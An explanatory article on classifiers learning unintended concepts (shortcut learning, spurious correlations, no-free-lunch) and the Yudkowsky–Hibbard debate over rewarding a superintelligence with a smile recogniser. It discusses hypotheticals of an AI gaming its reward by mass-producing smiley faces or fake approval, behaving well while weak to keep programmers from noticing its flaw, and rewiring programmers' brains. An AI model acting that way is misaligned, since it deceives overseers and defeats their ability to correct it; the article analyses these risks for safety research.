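# When the concept a classifier learns differs from the one intended

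## What does it mean for a classifier to learn a different concept from the one intended?

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". A modern classifier learns its rule from examples that people have labelled. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers agree with the labels. The method works well, but many different rules can give the right answers on the same examples, and the procedure may arrive at one that nobody intended. A classifier that has learned such a rule can pass its makers' tests and still give wrong answers when the inputs change.

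In the best-known thought experiment on this problem, from a book chapter on the risks of artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a network trained to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) documents several names that machine-learning researchers use for learning an unintended concept, including "shortcut learning", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behaviour". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was in fact reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he could not see a face.

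### Features, regions and tests

A feature is any property of the input that might help to decide the label, such as the curve of a mouth, the colour of the background, or the brightness of one corner. A trained classifier combines features to divide the space of all possible inputs into decision regions, one for each label. The region for "smiling" contains every image the classifier would give that label, including images that no camera has taken, and this whole set is the learned concept. The intended concept is the category the trainers had in mind when they labelled the examples, and training compares the two concepts only on those examples.

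A large network can match the labels on its training examples simply by memorising them, so engineers set some labelled examples aside, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the ones they set aside. This held-out test can detect memorising, because a memorised list is no help with a new picture, but it can't detect a flaw that both sets of examples share.

A little notation shows why. Write P for the process that produced the examples, C for the intended concept and L for the learned one. If the labels follow C, the error rate on the held-out test is an estimate of

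P(C △ L),

the probability that P produces an input on which C and L disagree. (The triangle stands for the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets.) Suppose C and L disagree about a million kinds of picture and P produces none of them. The expected error is then zero, and a test set ten times as large will only estimate that zero more precisely. Once the inputs come from some other process, as Yudkowsky wrote in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, past success carries no statistical guarantee.

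In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. The held-out pictures followed the same pattern, so the network would have passed with any of the three, and it did pass. When the researchers tested it on pictures where position no longer indicated shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the rule based on position. A test with objects of random size would have exposed the pixel-counting rule in the same way, but such tests can eliminate only rules based on features that someone thought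 to vary.

### A worked example: the word on the face

Suppose every training picture shows a face with a word printed across it. The smiling faces carry the word HAPPY and the others carry the word SAD. There are four possible combinations of expression and word, but the training data contain only two. This example is based on the HappyFaces image sets from *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*.

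| | The word is HAPPY | The word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **The face smiles** | In training, labelled positive. Both classifiers: positive | Not in training. Expression classifier: positive. Word classifier: negative |
| **The face does not smile** | Not in training. Expression classifier: negative. Word classifier: positive | In training, labelled negative. Both classifiers: negative |

One classifier uses the expression and the other uses the word. They agree on every training picture and every held-out picture from the same source, but disagree on every picture in the other two cells. Those cells contain no training pictures, so there are four ways to label them. A third classifier that requires both a smile and the word HAPPY, and a fourth that accepts either, would fit the training data too.

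If the trainers meant the classifier to learn the expression, then the shape of the mouth is a core feature, a property of the input that belongs to the intended concept. The printed word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't part of the intended concept. A smiling face marked SAD is a conflict example, an input on which the core feature and the shortcut indicate different labels. In the stars-and-moons pictures, a star in one of the moons' corners is also a conflict example.

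A test needs conflict examples, and the score depends on how many it includes. If the four cells of the test set held equal numbers of pictures, the word classifier would score 50 per cent by the trainers' standard, which is no better than chance. If only one picture in a hundred were a conflict example, it would score 99 per cent, and most people would call it excellent. Researchers who study shortcuts therefore often report accuracy separately for each cell, or only for the worst one.

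*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction mathematically. It splits an input with label y into two parts, x = (x_c, x_s). The part x_c is core if its distribution, given the label, is the same in training and in testing, so that P_train(x_c | y) = P_test(x_c | y). The part x_s is spurious if P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_test(x_s | y). One of the paper's data sets contains handwritten digits whose colour usually goes with the digit. In 2.5 per cent of the training pictures it doesn't, and these conflict examples penalise a classifier that goes by colour alone. The HAPPY and SAD pictures include no such examples.

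### Spurious for what purpose?

Under Barsbey and colleagues' definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on what happens to change between training and testing. If every picture in the world had the right word printed on it, the word would not count as spurious, however little the trainers cared about it. *Navigating Shortcuts* defines spuriousness by the task instead. Someone decides which input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation, even a perfect one, between the target and another feature is spurious.

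The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The background is a shortcut if the classifier is meant to judge birds by their bodies. If it is meant to judge them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the body is the spurious one, though the photographs and labels can stay the same. Similarly, the expression classifier in the table above would be at fault if the purpose were to read printed words.

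The survey also distinguishes two sources of such correlations. Some come from careless data collection, as when only the photographs of waterbirds bear a photographer's signature, and a better sample would remove them. Others exist in the world. Even a perfectly random sample of living waterbirds would show most of them near water, so more careful sampling would not remove the correlation.

Under the stricter definition used in statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that machine-learning researchers hardly ever mean this. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are spuriously correlated in the statistical sense, because both depend on the phase of the moon and neither affects the other. Yet a model that predicted tides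 from moonlight might do fairly well, and few engineers would object to it.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to carry over to new data. Others were that the feature is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Only 12 papers relied on causation. A paper could count in more than one category. These standards can conflict. For example, a program that reads medical scans using signs no doctor has noticed does not work as a human would, but it may be exactly what the hospital wants. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness reflects the expectations of developers and users more than any property of the data.

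That conclusion seems right, but it does not make what a classifier has learned a matter of taste. Once people have chosen the purpose, whether a given classifier follows the mouth or the word is a fact about that classifier, and testing it on examples where the two conflict will show which one it follows.

### Four ways in which the inputs can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a classifier's training inputs and the process that produces the inputs it receives in use. There are several kinds of shift, and they require different things of a classifier.

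The mildest shift is a change in the proportions of familiar groups. Suppose one in ten faces in the training data belongs to a child, but in use half do, and nothing else changes. If accuracy falls, the classifier was already worse on children and its average accuracy concealed this. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) uses the common name for this change, subpopulation shift.

The link between a feature and the label can also change, as when the printed words stop matching the expressions. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, illustrate this with coloured shapes. In training every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while in testing any shape may have any colour. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks from scratch in the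 standard way on Waterbirds, a widely used data set of water birds and land birds shown against water or land. Accuracy was 88.8 per cent on pictures like those in training and 32.2 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 per cent, and a network that merely found the rare combinations difficult would score close to that. The much lower score suggests that the networks were following the background when it conflicted with the bird.

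A classifier can locate the right object and still name it by its surroundings. In a related experiment, *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) had networks mark the pixels belonging to a bird and name its type. The test set contained equal numbers of all four combinations of bird type and background. Strengthening the correlation between type and background in training mainly increased the cases in which a network marked the bird but named the wrong type. Cases in which it missed the bird stayed comparatively few.

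The first two kinds overlap. If the groups are the four cells of a table, changing how many examples are in each cell also changes how well the word predicts the smile, so Li and colleagues count Waterbirds as subpopulation shift. The distinction is still useful because proportions can change without any shortcut, such as when the share of children increases.

A third possibility is that the same kind of object comes from a new source. In the Camelyon dataset, the task is to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. What counts as a tumour is the same at all four, but the slides may differ in staining and in how staff collected the samples. Li and colleagues found that standard training gave 95.2 per cent accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals and 78.3 per cent on images from the new one.

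The last kind is an entirely new type of object, such as a cat, a cartoon or a marble bust given to a classifier trained only on photographs of human faces. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for the arrival of classes absent from training. Unlike the other three kinds, this one can leave the intended concept itself unsettled, because a classifier with two labels must give one of them to the bust and the trainers may never have considered which would be right. The intended concept can also change over time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes labels whose definition changes as knowledge grows. A classifier can learn the old definition perfectly, with no fault in its training, and still be wrong by the new one.

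*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) instead divides the field into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) sets out the classical scheme, which starts from the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels and classifies shifts by which component has changed. In "covariate shift", for instance, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The HAPPY and SAD pictures are an example if the trainers meant expression. The correct label for each picture stays the same and only the pictures that appear change, but a classifier can still fail badly.

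Real cases usually involve more than one kind of shift. Jeon and colleagues mention a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test pictures come from new cameras and some animals are much rarer than others. They trained over 100,000 models on single and combined shifts. Combined shifts usually reduced performance more than a single shift did, but when one shift was much harder than the rest, it accounted for most of the drop.

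### The word "attractor"

The tiny smiley face belongs with the wholly new kinds of object. Yudkowsky asked whether the network would put the picture "into the same attractor" as a smiling human face. The term "attractor" comes from the study of systems that change over time. In a recurrent network, the units feed their outputs back into one another, so activity keeps changing after the input has arrived. In some of these networks, activity settles, and many different starting points lead to the same stable state, called an attractor. Such a network can classify pictures by the state in which its activity settles.

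*Reply to AIRisk* (Bill Hibbard, 2006) took the question to be about a feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output without settling into a stable state. Such a network has no attractors in this sense, so the natural reading of the phrase is "into the same decision region". (The exact counterpart of a decision region is the attractor's basin, the set of all starting points that lead to it.) On that reading, the question is whether the learned concept, the full set of images that the network would label as smiling, includes the tiny smiley face. The two pictures need not look alike or lie close together in the space of images, since a decision region can consist of many separate pieces. They need only receive the same label, and any trained network will give the tiny picture some label, even if its makers never considered such a picture.

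## Would a network trained on smiling faces accept a tiny picture of a smiley face?

Yudkowsky asked this question to criticise a proposal by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had suggested making very intelligent machines safe by training them to recognise human happiness and building the result into them as their basic values. In 2006 the two men argued by email about how far anyone could predict what such a network would accept, and whether great intelligence would guarantee the right answer. Other people have continued the argument since.

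### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, looked for an alternative to Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. He thought any set of laws would be ambiguous, and he worried that a "super-intelligent lawyer" would search them for loopholes. His alternative drew on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If the reward depended on human happiness, the machine would learn to make people happy without anyone writing down how.

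Under the plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then "hard-wire" what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that happy people acted as a reward and unhappy people as a penalty. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and treat those predictions as values too.

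Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore advised against reducing its values to a single number and proposed as a model a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it risky to make machines want human company, because people sometimes prefer to be alone. These warnings all concern what a machine should do with its measure of happiness, not whether the trained recogniser would be measuring happiness at all.

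### The galaxy of smiley faces

Yudkowsky quoted the plan in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He used it to illustrate "technical failure", in which a program runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers expected. He asked how the network would classify a tiny smiley face, and then whether a superintelligent machine with such a network for its values would cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

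In his scenario, the machine behaves well while it is weak because it can only obtain smiles by doing useful work for people. Once it can build objects molecule by molecule, it can produce anything the network accepts. If the network accepts smiley faces, they may be much easier to make than contented people. The flaw would have existed from the start, but the makers would discover it only when they could no longer correct it.

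In a commentary published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a reprint of material from the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen objected that Yudkowsky didn't explain how the machine gets from the first stage to the second. He added that the risks might depend on the engineering route. A machine that reasons explicitly from stated principles might fail differently from one that learns everything from examples. This is a fair criticism of the second question, but anyone can test the first on an ordinary network, without a superintelligence.

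Hibbard read a draft in June 2006 and replied with three complaints on several public mailing lists, in a thread titled *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006). First, he said he had never proposed using networks like the one in the story Yudkowsky told next, about an army tank detector that had learned to recognise cloudy weather (the story may be apocryphal). Second, he argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and tiny smiley faces would not fool it. Third, he said he had already replaced the 2001 plan with a better one. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* mostly answers the second complaint. It makes four claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

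### The examples allow both answers

The essay describes an imaginary training set in which three smiles are labeled positive, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are labeled negative. The machine later encounters another human smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some microscopic factories and two molecular smiley faces. At least two concepts fit every label in the training set. Of the new cases, one concept includes only the human smile, while the other also includes the molecular smiley faces.

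Yudkowsky had used a slightly different set of examples in an email of 12 June 2006. The negative examples were dogs, cats, boats and cars, so a program that detected any human face would have fitted the labels perfectly. The later version adds frowns, which rules out that concept but still allows one based on an upturned curve beneath two dots, because no negative example has that pattern.

This first claim is logically correct but limited, because a network won't necessarily learn a concept just because it fits the labels. An astronomically large number of concepts fit any realistic training set, and most are so strange that no network would ever learn them. Yudkowsky agreed that which concept a network learns depends on inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learning method to one concept rather than others that fit the same data.

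Yudkowsky put the point more modestly in a 2011 restatement, quoted in Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He wrote that even with a million training cases, nobody could assume that the simplest boundary around the positive examples would exclude every smiley face a machine might build. This version puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the machine is safe, without predicting what any given network would do.

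In his published reply to the chapter, Hibbard pointed out that engineers can train even simple networks to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human ones. He was surely right, since they need only add some smiley faces to the negative examples. But the original question was about a network trained without such examples. Adding them also works only for the cases that somebody thinks of. Yudkowsky then mentioned a tiny and very realistic sculpture of a human face, which a network that had learned to reject cartoons might still accept.

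### Telling two things apart and deciding whether both count

Hibbard had written that a good recogniser would make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky agreed that discriminating was trivial, because different images are different strings of ones and zeros, and a program can tell them apart by comparing the strings. Classifying them is harder because nothing in a picture indicates which category the trainers have in mind.

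Let r(x) be a network's internal description of an image x, and let h be the final step that turns this description into a label. The network can tell a human smile a from a smiley face b if r(a) ≠ r(b), but it will still give them the same label if h(r(a)) = h(r(b)). A useful smile detector has to give the same label to many images it can tell apart, because smiling faces differ in age, lighting and angle.

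In the discussion of the essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of a person who smiles after a fire has burned half of their face. A superintelligent machine would certainly notice that this smile was unusual, but a smiley face is unusual too. At least for Hibbard's purpose, only the person's smile should count, so noticing that a case is unusual isn't enough to decide how to classify it.

Yudkowsky also reversed the tank story in his June email. Suppose the trainers had wanted to sort photographs by weather, and the network had learned to detect tanks instead. They could have used the same photographs and labels, and would have thought the network stupid for missing the difference between sun and cloud. Yudkowsky (2006) had suggested in an earlier message that people tend to measure "stupidity" by distance from their own goals. A network the size of a galaxy could make the same supposed mistake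 if given the same examples.

In his email of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) accepted part of this, agreeing that it was better to speak of a machine that would "classify in the same way humans do" than of one that would recognise things as accurately as humans do. He then argued that people must agree about most classifications, or they could not understand one another, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn to agree with them too, provided it was rewarded for agreeing. There would be borderline cases, but he did not think a molecular smiley face was one of them, because almost everyone would say that it isn't a human.

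This argument is better than his first because it concerns classification and gives a reason to expect it to be correct. But it also changes the proposal. The reward in the 2001 plan came from a recogniser that engineers had trained and then left unchanged, whereas in the new argument it comes from continuing agreement with people. That is closer to the revised plan Hibbard had published in 2004.

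### Does the *Mona Lisa* smile?

Most people asked to sort paintings by expression would put the *Mona Lisa* with the smiles, although, as Yudkowsky observed, she is only paint. The same people would leave her out if they were counting the gallery's smiling visitors. The word "smile" has more than one legitimate extension (the set of things it applies to), and people choose between them according to what they want to know, without changing their minds about what the word means.

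The table below compares three purposes for which someone might train a smile detector.

| What the camera sees | Does it show a smile? | Is a living person smiling? | Is a happy person there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contented person smiling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unhappy person frowning | No | No | No |
| The *Mona Lisa* | Yes | No | No |
| A tiny smiley face | Yes | No | No |
| An unhappy person forcing a smile | Yes | Yes | No |
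| A contented person with a blank expression | No | No | Yes |

If the training pictures include only the cases in the first two rows, their labels fit all three columns equally well. A network that accepted the smiley face would then be wrong for Hibbard's purpose, though it would suit someone indexing drawings. The middle column excludes the smiley face, but Hibbard needed the last one. That is probably why he included voices and body language, which can reveal that a smile is forced.

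Yudkowsky went further, writing that the judgement against the smiley face reflects an "unnatural category", whose boundary depends sensitively on complicated human values. He thought people overlook this because they apply their values without noticing. They also forget that a system with different goals may accept an extension of the category that seems absurd to them.

The smiley face is a weak example of this stronger claim. To exclude it, a machine needs the idea of a living person, and Hibbard could reasonably say that people hardly ever disagree about who is one. The essay has a more convincing example in Terri Schiavo, an American woman whom doctors kept alive after severe brain damage. People disagreed bitterly about whether withdrawing her life support would be murder. Yudkowsky imagined training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was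 on life support, so nobody labelling the pictures would have needed to consider the questions her case raised, and the labels could not contain the answer, however cleverly the machine analysed them.

That example limits Hibbard's appeal to consensus, because in some new cases there is no consensus for a machine to learn. It does not show that most new cases are like this. Someone who built a machine to promote happiness would have to deal with disputed cases, such as new ways of living or of altering the brain, as well as cases like smiley faces, where people already agree.

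### A perfect smile detector would still be a bad goal

Yudkowsky argued that the outcome would still be terrible even if the machine learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it would please its programmers, since that would be the only way to get smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and make endless copies of them.

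Here the network has learned what its trainers meant by "smile", but a smile was only evidence of what they wanted. The trainers chose the wrong target, which the chapter calls "philosophical failure" to distinguish it from a difference between the learned concept and the intended one. That failure needs a different remedy, because better training data would only help with a mistake about where the category ends.

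Hibbard could fairly have objected that he never proposed maximising smiles. He wanted machines to value happiness, and he mentioned predicted happiness, health and wealth as well as expressions. But the part of the plan that Yudkowsky attacked used a recogniser trained on expressions to provide the reward, and predictions of its output would have the same faults. Measures of health and wealth would broaden the goal, but they would need their own definitions, and Hibbard did not say how a machine should weigh them against smiles.

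The danger in this fourth claim arises only when a powerful system looks for ways to obtain the positive label, since a program that just sorts photographs cannot alter anyone's face. A commenter on *Magical Categories* thought Yudkowsky had missed an implication. If such a machine could foresee its later powers, its programmers' few smiles would matter very little to it compared with what it could obtain later. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to keep them from noticing the problem.

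### Could a machine that fills the galaxy fail to know a face?

Hibbard's most forceful objection was that the scenario contradicts itself. He said Yudkowsky assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human being, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason. Many people find the objection persuasive, and Loosemore thought most people outside the field shared it.

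The intelligence and the mistake can be in different parts of the machine. Suppose engineers train a recogniser on smiling faces, find that it works, and fix it in place as the source of reward. The machine later develops an excellent model of the world that can predict the result of any plan, including how the recogniser will respond. One plan leads to a billion happy people and a billion positive responses. Another leads to a trillion smiley faces, no happy people and a trillion positive responses, because the recogniser happens to accept smiley faces. A machine that simply chooses the plan with the most positive responses will choose the second. Its model of the world correctly predicts that the smiley faces are not people, but the machine doesn't use that prediction when it chooses.

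People often illustrate this point with a genie who knows what a wish meant but does not care. *The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015) traces the idea to David Hume, who noticed that statements about what ought to happen do not follow from statements about what does happen. Two machines could have identical beliefs and plan equally well, yet rank the same two futures in opposite orders, because knowledge of the world does not determine the ranking.

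A machine that understands what its makers meant will repair the recogniser, and so correct its values, only if something already in it leads it to do so. Its makers have to build that in at the beginning, when the machine is not yet intelligent enough to help them specify it. In 2006, Hibbard wrote that a superintelligence might decide to modify itself after realising what would make people happier. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was imagining himself in the machine's position and predicting what he would do there.

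This argument answers the charge of contradiction, and it applies directly to the 2001 plan, in which the recogniser stays fixed while the rest of the machine becomes more capable. It does not prove that every intelligent machine would have the problem, because its premise is that the source of the machine's goals is separate from its later knowledge, or at least does not improve along with it. Engineers might build a system in which the two develop together, or one that takes instructions in ordinary language after learning what people mean by them. They would still need to investigate whether that system acts on its best understanding.

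The objection is still made under the name "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* describes a critic who uses it against the idea that a machine could be smarter than humans in every respect and still misunderstand a request to fix climate change. It gives the standard reply, that understanding a request does not make a machine want to fulfil it, but also suggests that the disagreement points towards a neglected approach to making such machines safe. This seems a reasonable way to treat Hibbard's point, because a machine's understanding of human concepts may be very useful to its designers, though they still have to get the machine to act on it.

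Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a related objection when *Magical Categories* appeared. He argued that a capable learner forms deep abstractions, which are concepts that go beyond surface appearance, and so would be unlikely to confuse a curved line with a person's happiness.

Yudkowsky accepted that deep abstractions were important but denied that each example has only one. An apple is red, a product of evolution, and something people buy and sell. The second and third descriptions are much deeper than the first, but they define different categories. He added that if a machine could tell smiles from happiness, this would count against Hibbard's plan, because a machine rewarded for smiles would keep pursuing them even though it knew they were not happiness.

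The apple example shows that depth alone does not determine a category. Legg's objection may still be partly right, because depth could reduce the number of likely categories. A learner that relies on the causes of things is less likely to group a person with a drawing than one that relies on outlines, but experiments are needed to find out how much less likely.

### Letting people correct the concept

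In his 2004 plan, Hibbard abandoned the fixed recogniser. He still thought engineers could create one by training on labelled examples, but he thought it safer for the machine to keep learning, because the world would change, especially under the influence of machine intelligence. The new design had two layers of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded when the first detected happiness. By 2006 Hibbard said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 version.

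Yudkowsky argued that the two plans do not differ in any relevant way, because the revision only moves the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement. Instead of tiny smiley faces, the machine could make tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" In the essay, he imagined it producing countless objects that, by its own concepts, resembled programmers saying that hydrogen atoms were happy.

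The revision does, however, let people correct the machine when it makes its first smiley faces. Yudkowsky had complained that a machine trained on the first plan would receive no correction about smiley faces early on, since it could not yet make any. He did not think the chance to correct it later would help, because by the time the first smiley faces appeared, the machine would be so powerful that people's frowns would count for little against a vast number of smiling objects. Human correction could work if the machine made one smiley face and waited for a response, but not if it made a trillion before anyone could respond.

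The design as Hibbard described it has another weakness. Agreement has to come from "the currently recognized set of humans", so the machine's concept of a human determines whose opinions count, and those opinions then shape the concept. If the machine mistook loudspeakers for people, their recorded approval would help confirm the mistake. Hibbard would presumably answer that people agree almost unanimously about who is human and that an intelligent machine would learn this early. That may well be true of the cases people have met so far, but a machine able to invent new objects would keep producing cases they haven't met.

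Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to test a stronger version of the plan, with safeguards against other bad outcomes. One safeguard had the machine assign the greatest possible unhappiness to people who had died, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Another gave more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Most of the safeguards govern how the machine adds up happiness, and they depend on it already being able to identify people and tell how they feel.

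Loosemore suggested a different form of human correction, in which engineers would add "checking code" to compare the machine's plans with what its programmers said they intended and intervene if they did not match. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and called it an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most fully by rewiring their brains.

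Loosemore found this absurd. He wrote that if the machine has to ask before it acts, it would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming without argument that the machine would put efficiency above everything else, and he thought designers could avoid the disaster by giving efficiency a lower priority.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore each seem to be right about a different design. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine tries to increase its programmers' satisfaction, and altering the programmers is one way to do that. This has little to do with efficiency. Loosemore's version is safer because its check is a condition that a plan must meet before the machine may carry it out, which gives the machine no reason to produce approval in bulk. But the machine must still recognise its programmers, their genuine consent, and the point at which preparing a plan becomes carrying it out.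 The loudspeaker example illustrates how a concept of consent might go wrong.

Loosemore also argued that the scenario assumes a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible. He noted that engineers routinely put sanity checks into their systems, and that an intelligent machine would know its concepts were imprecise and its reasoning fallible. This would be a strong reply if the machine had mistaken smiley faces for happy people. But in the fixed recogniser scenario it has not made that mistake, and doubting its beliefs would not change what it is built to pursue. Doubt would help only if the machine also treated its goal as uncertain.

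Loosemore expected most of the safety to come from a different kind of architecture, which he called "swarm relaxation". Such a system would have no single statement of its goal. Many small elements would adjust to one another until they satisfied a large number of weak constraints as well as they could. A smiley face might satisfy the constraint on the shape of the mouth but violate others that concern bodies, voices or the ability to feel anything, so one faulty element would be less likely to decide the outcome. Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had built a complete intelligence of this kind, but he counted human beings as about seven billion working examples and said there were none of the logical machines that he thought Yudkowsky had in mind. Human beings do generally agree that a smiley face is not a happy person, but the intended concept comes from them, so their agreement is weak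 evidence about whether an artificial system with a similar architecture would draw the boundary in the same place.

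## Why do the training examples not settle which concept is learned?

A labelled example rules out every concept that gives it the wrong label. The number of concepts left depends on the number at the start, and we can count them if the domain is small enough.

Suppose pictures of faces differ in only three yes-or-no ways: whether the mouth turns up, whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing, and whether the background is light or dark. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible pictures. A concept assigns yes or no to each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible concepts. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) make the same calculation for bowls of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not.

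Suppose the trainers label the four photographs, marking the two with upturned mouths positive and the other two negative. Each label halves the number of concepts that still fit, so the four labels reduce it from 256 to 16. These 16 all classify the photographs the same way, but there is one for every possible way of classifying the four drawings. The table shows three of the 16 concepts.

| Picture | Any upturned mouth | An upturned mouth in a photograph | An upturned mouth in a photograph, or any drawing on a dark background |
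|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, mouth up (labelled positive) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph, mouth down (labelled negative) | No | No | No |
| Drawing, mouth up, light background | Yes | No | No |
| Drawing, mouth up, dark background | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drawing, mouth down, light background | No | No | No |
| Drawing, mouth down, dark background | No | No | Yes |

For any one drawing, exactly eight of the sixteen concepts include it. If we take one of the sixteen and change only whether it includes that drawing, the new concept still fits all the training labels, because none of them is for a drawing. The sixteen therefore form eight pairs, each with one concept that includes the drawing and one that excludes it. Labelling three of the four drawings would still leave two concepts, one that includes the fourth and one that excludes it. If we only count the concepts that fit the labels,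 a label gives information only about the object it is attached to.

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n possible objects and 2^(2^n) possible concepts, and m labelled objects rule out all but 2^(2^n − m) of those concepts. *Magical Categories* applies this to black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. A million labelled images would reduce the exponent, a number with 19,729 digits, by only a million. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* explains that a learner that treated all concepts alike would have to see every object individually.

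### The no-free-lunch theorem

If all the concepts that fit the data are equally likely to be correct, we can't expect any learning method to do better than guessing on new objects. This is roughly the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert published the classic version in the 1990s, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

In the example with eight pictures, whatever answers a method gives for the four drawings, all four are correct under one of the sixteen concepts, three are correct under four concepts, two under six, one under four, and none under one. Averaged over the sixteen concepts, the error rate is one half. The choice of method affects only which concepts fall into each group.

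In symbols, let A be any learning method, let f be the true labelling of all the objects, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives every possible f the same probability. If the training sample leaves out at least one object, then

E_{f ~ U} [error of A on the objects outside the sample] = 1/2.

The theorem counts only objects that were not in the training sample, and in this form it treats all mistakes as equally bad.

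Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates a strange consequence of this result with two scientists who have the same list of favourite learning methods. Both test the methods on held-out data, but one uses whichever does best, which is called cross-validation, while the other uses whichever does worst. Averaged over all possible labellings, the second scientist does just as well as the first. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct an actual case where the second scientist wins, and that he can hardly imagine anyone preferring that approach.

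Most critics of the theorem have attacked the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that learning is impossible by definition in a world governed by this distribution. Even after a thousand photographs of smiling people had been labelled positive, the next one would be equally likely to be labelled positive or negative. All methods do equally well in such a world, but this tells us little about ours. If labels in our world were this random, a classifier would have almost no chance of getting 950 out of 1,000 held-out pictures right.

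Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods and denies that he recommended it as a description of the world. He mainly concludes that a method does well when it is aligned with the problems it meets. He adds that it isn't enough to say that the real distribution is uneven, because an uneven distribution could favour either of two rival methods. If we average over all possible distributions, the methods tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs as much justification as the first, and that Wolpert must provide it.

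Their reply seems right to the extent that nobody has to accept that all learning methods are equally good. They also make a weaker claim, which does not assume the uniform distribution, that any method whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another method does well. No such method is best everywhere, so each must have an inductive bias that suits some situations and not others.

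Many standard methods require the user to supply a model, meaning a set of candidate rules, as well as data. Learning theory can show that such a method will do about as well as that set allows. If the only candidates were "the mouth turns up" and "the mouth turns down", a single labelled photograph would be enough to choose between them, but only because the user had already excluded the other 254 concepts.

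Assuming that the world is orderly counts against the last concept in the table, which has one rule for photographs and an unrelated one for drawings. It doesn't help much in choosing between the other two, since "any upturned mouth" and "an upturned mouth in a photograph" are both orderly. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1954 that even if we were assured that past patterns would continue, the past contains several patterns that would continue in different ways. Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this point with the theorem.

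### What can be promised about new kinds of input

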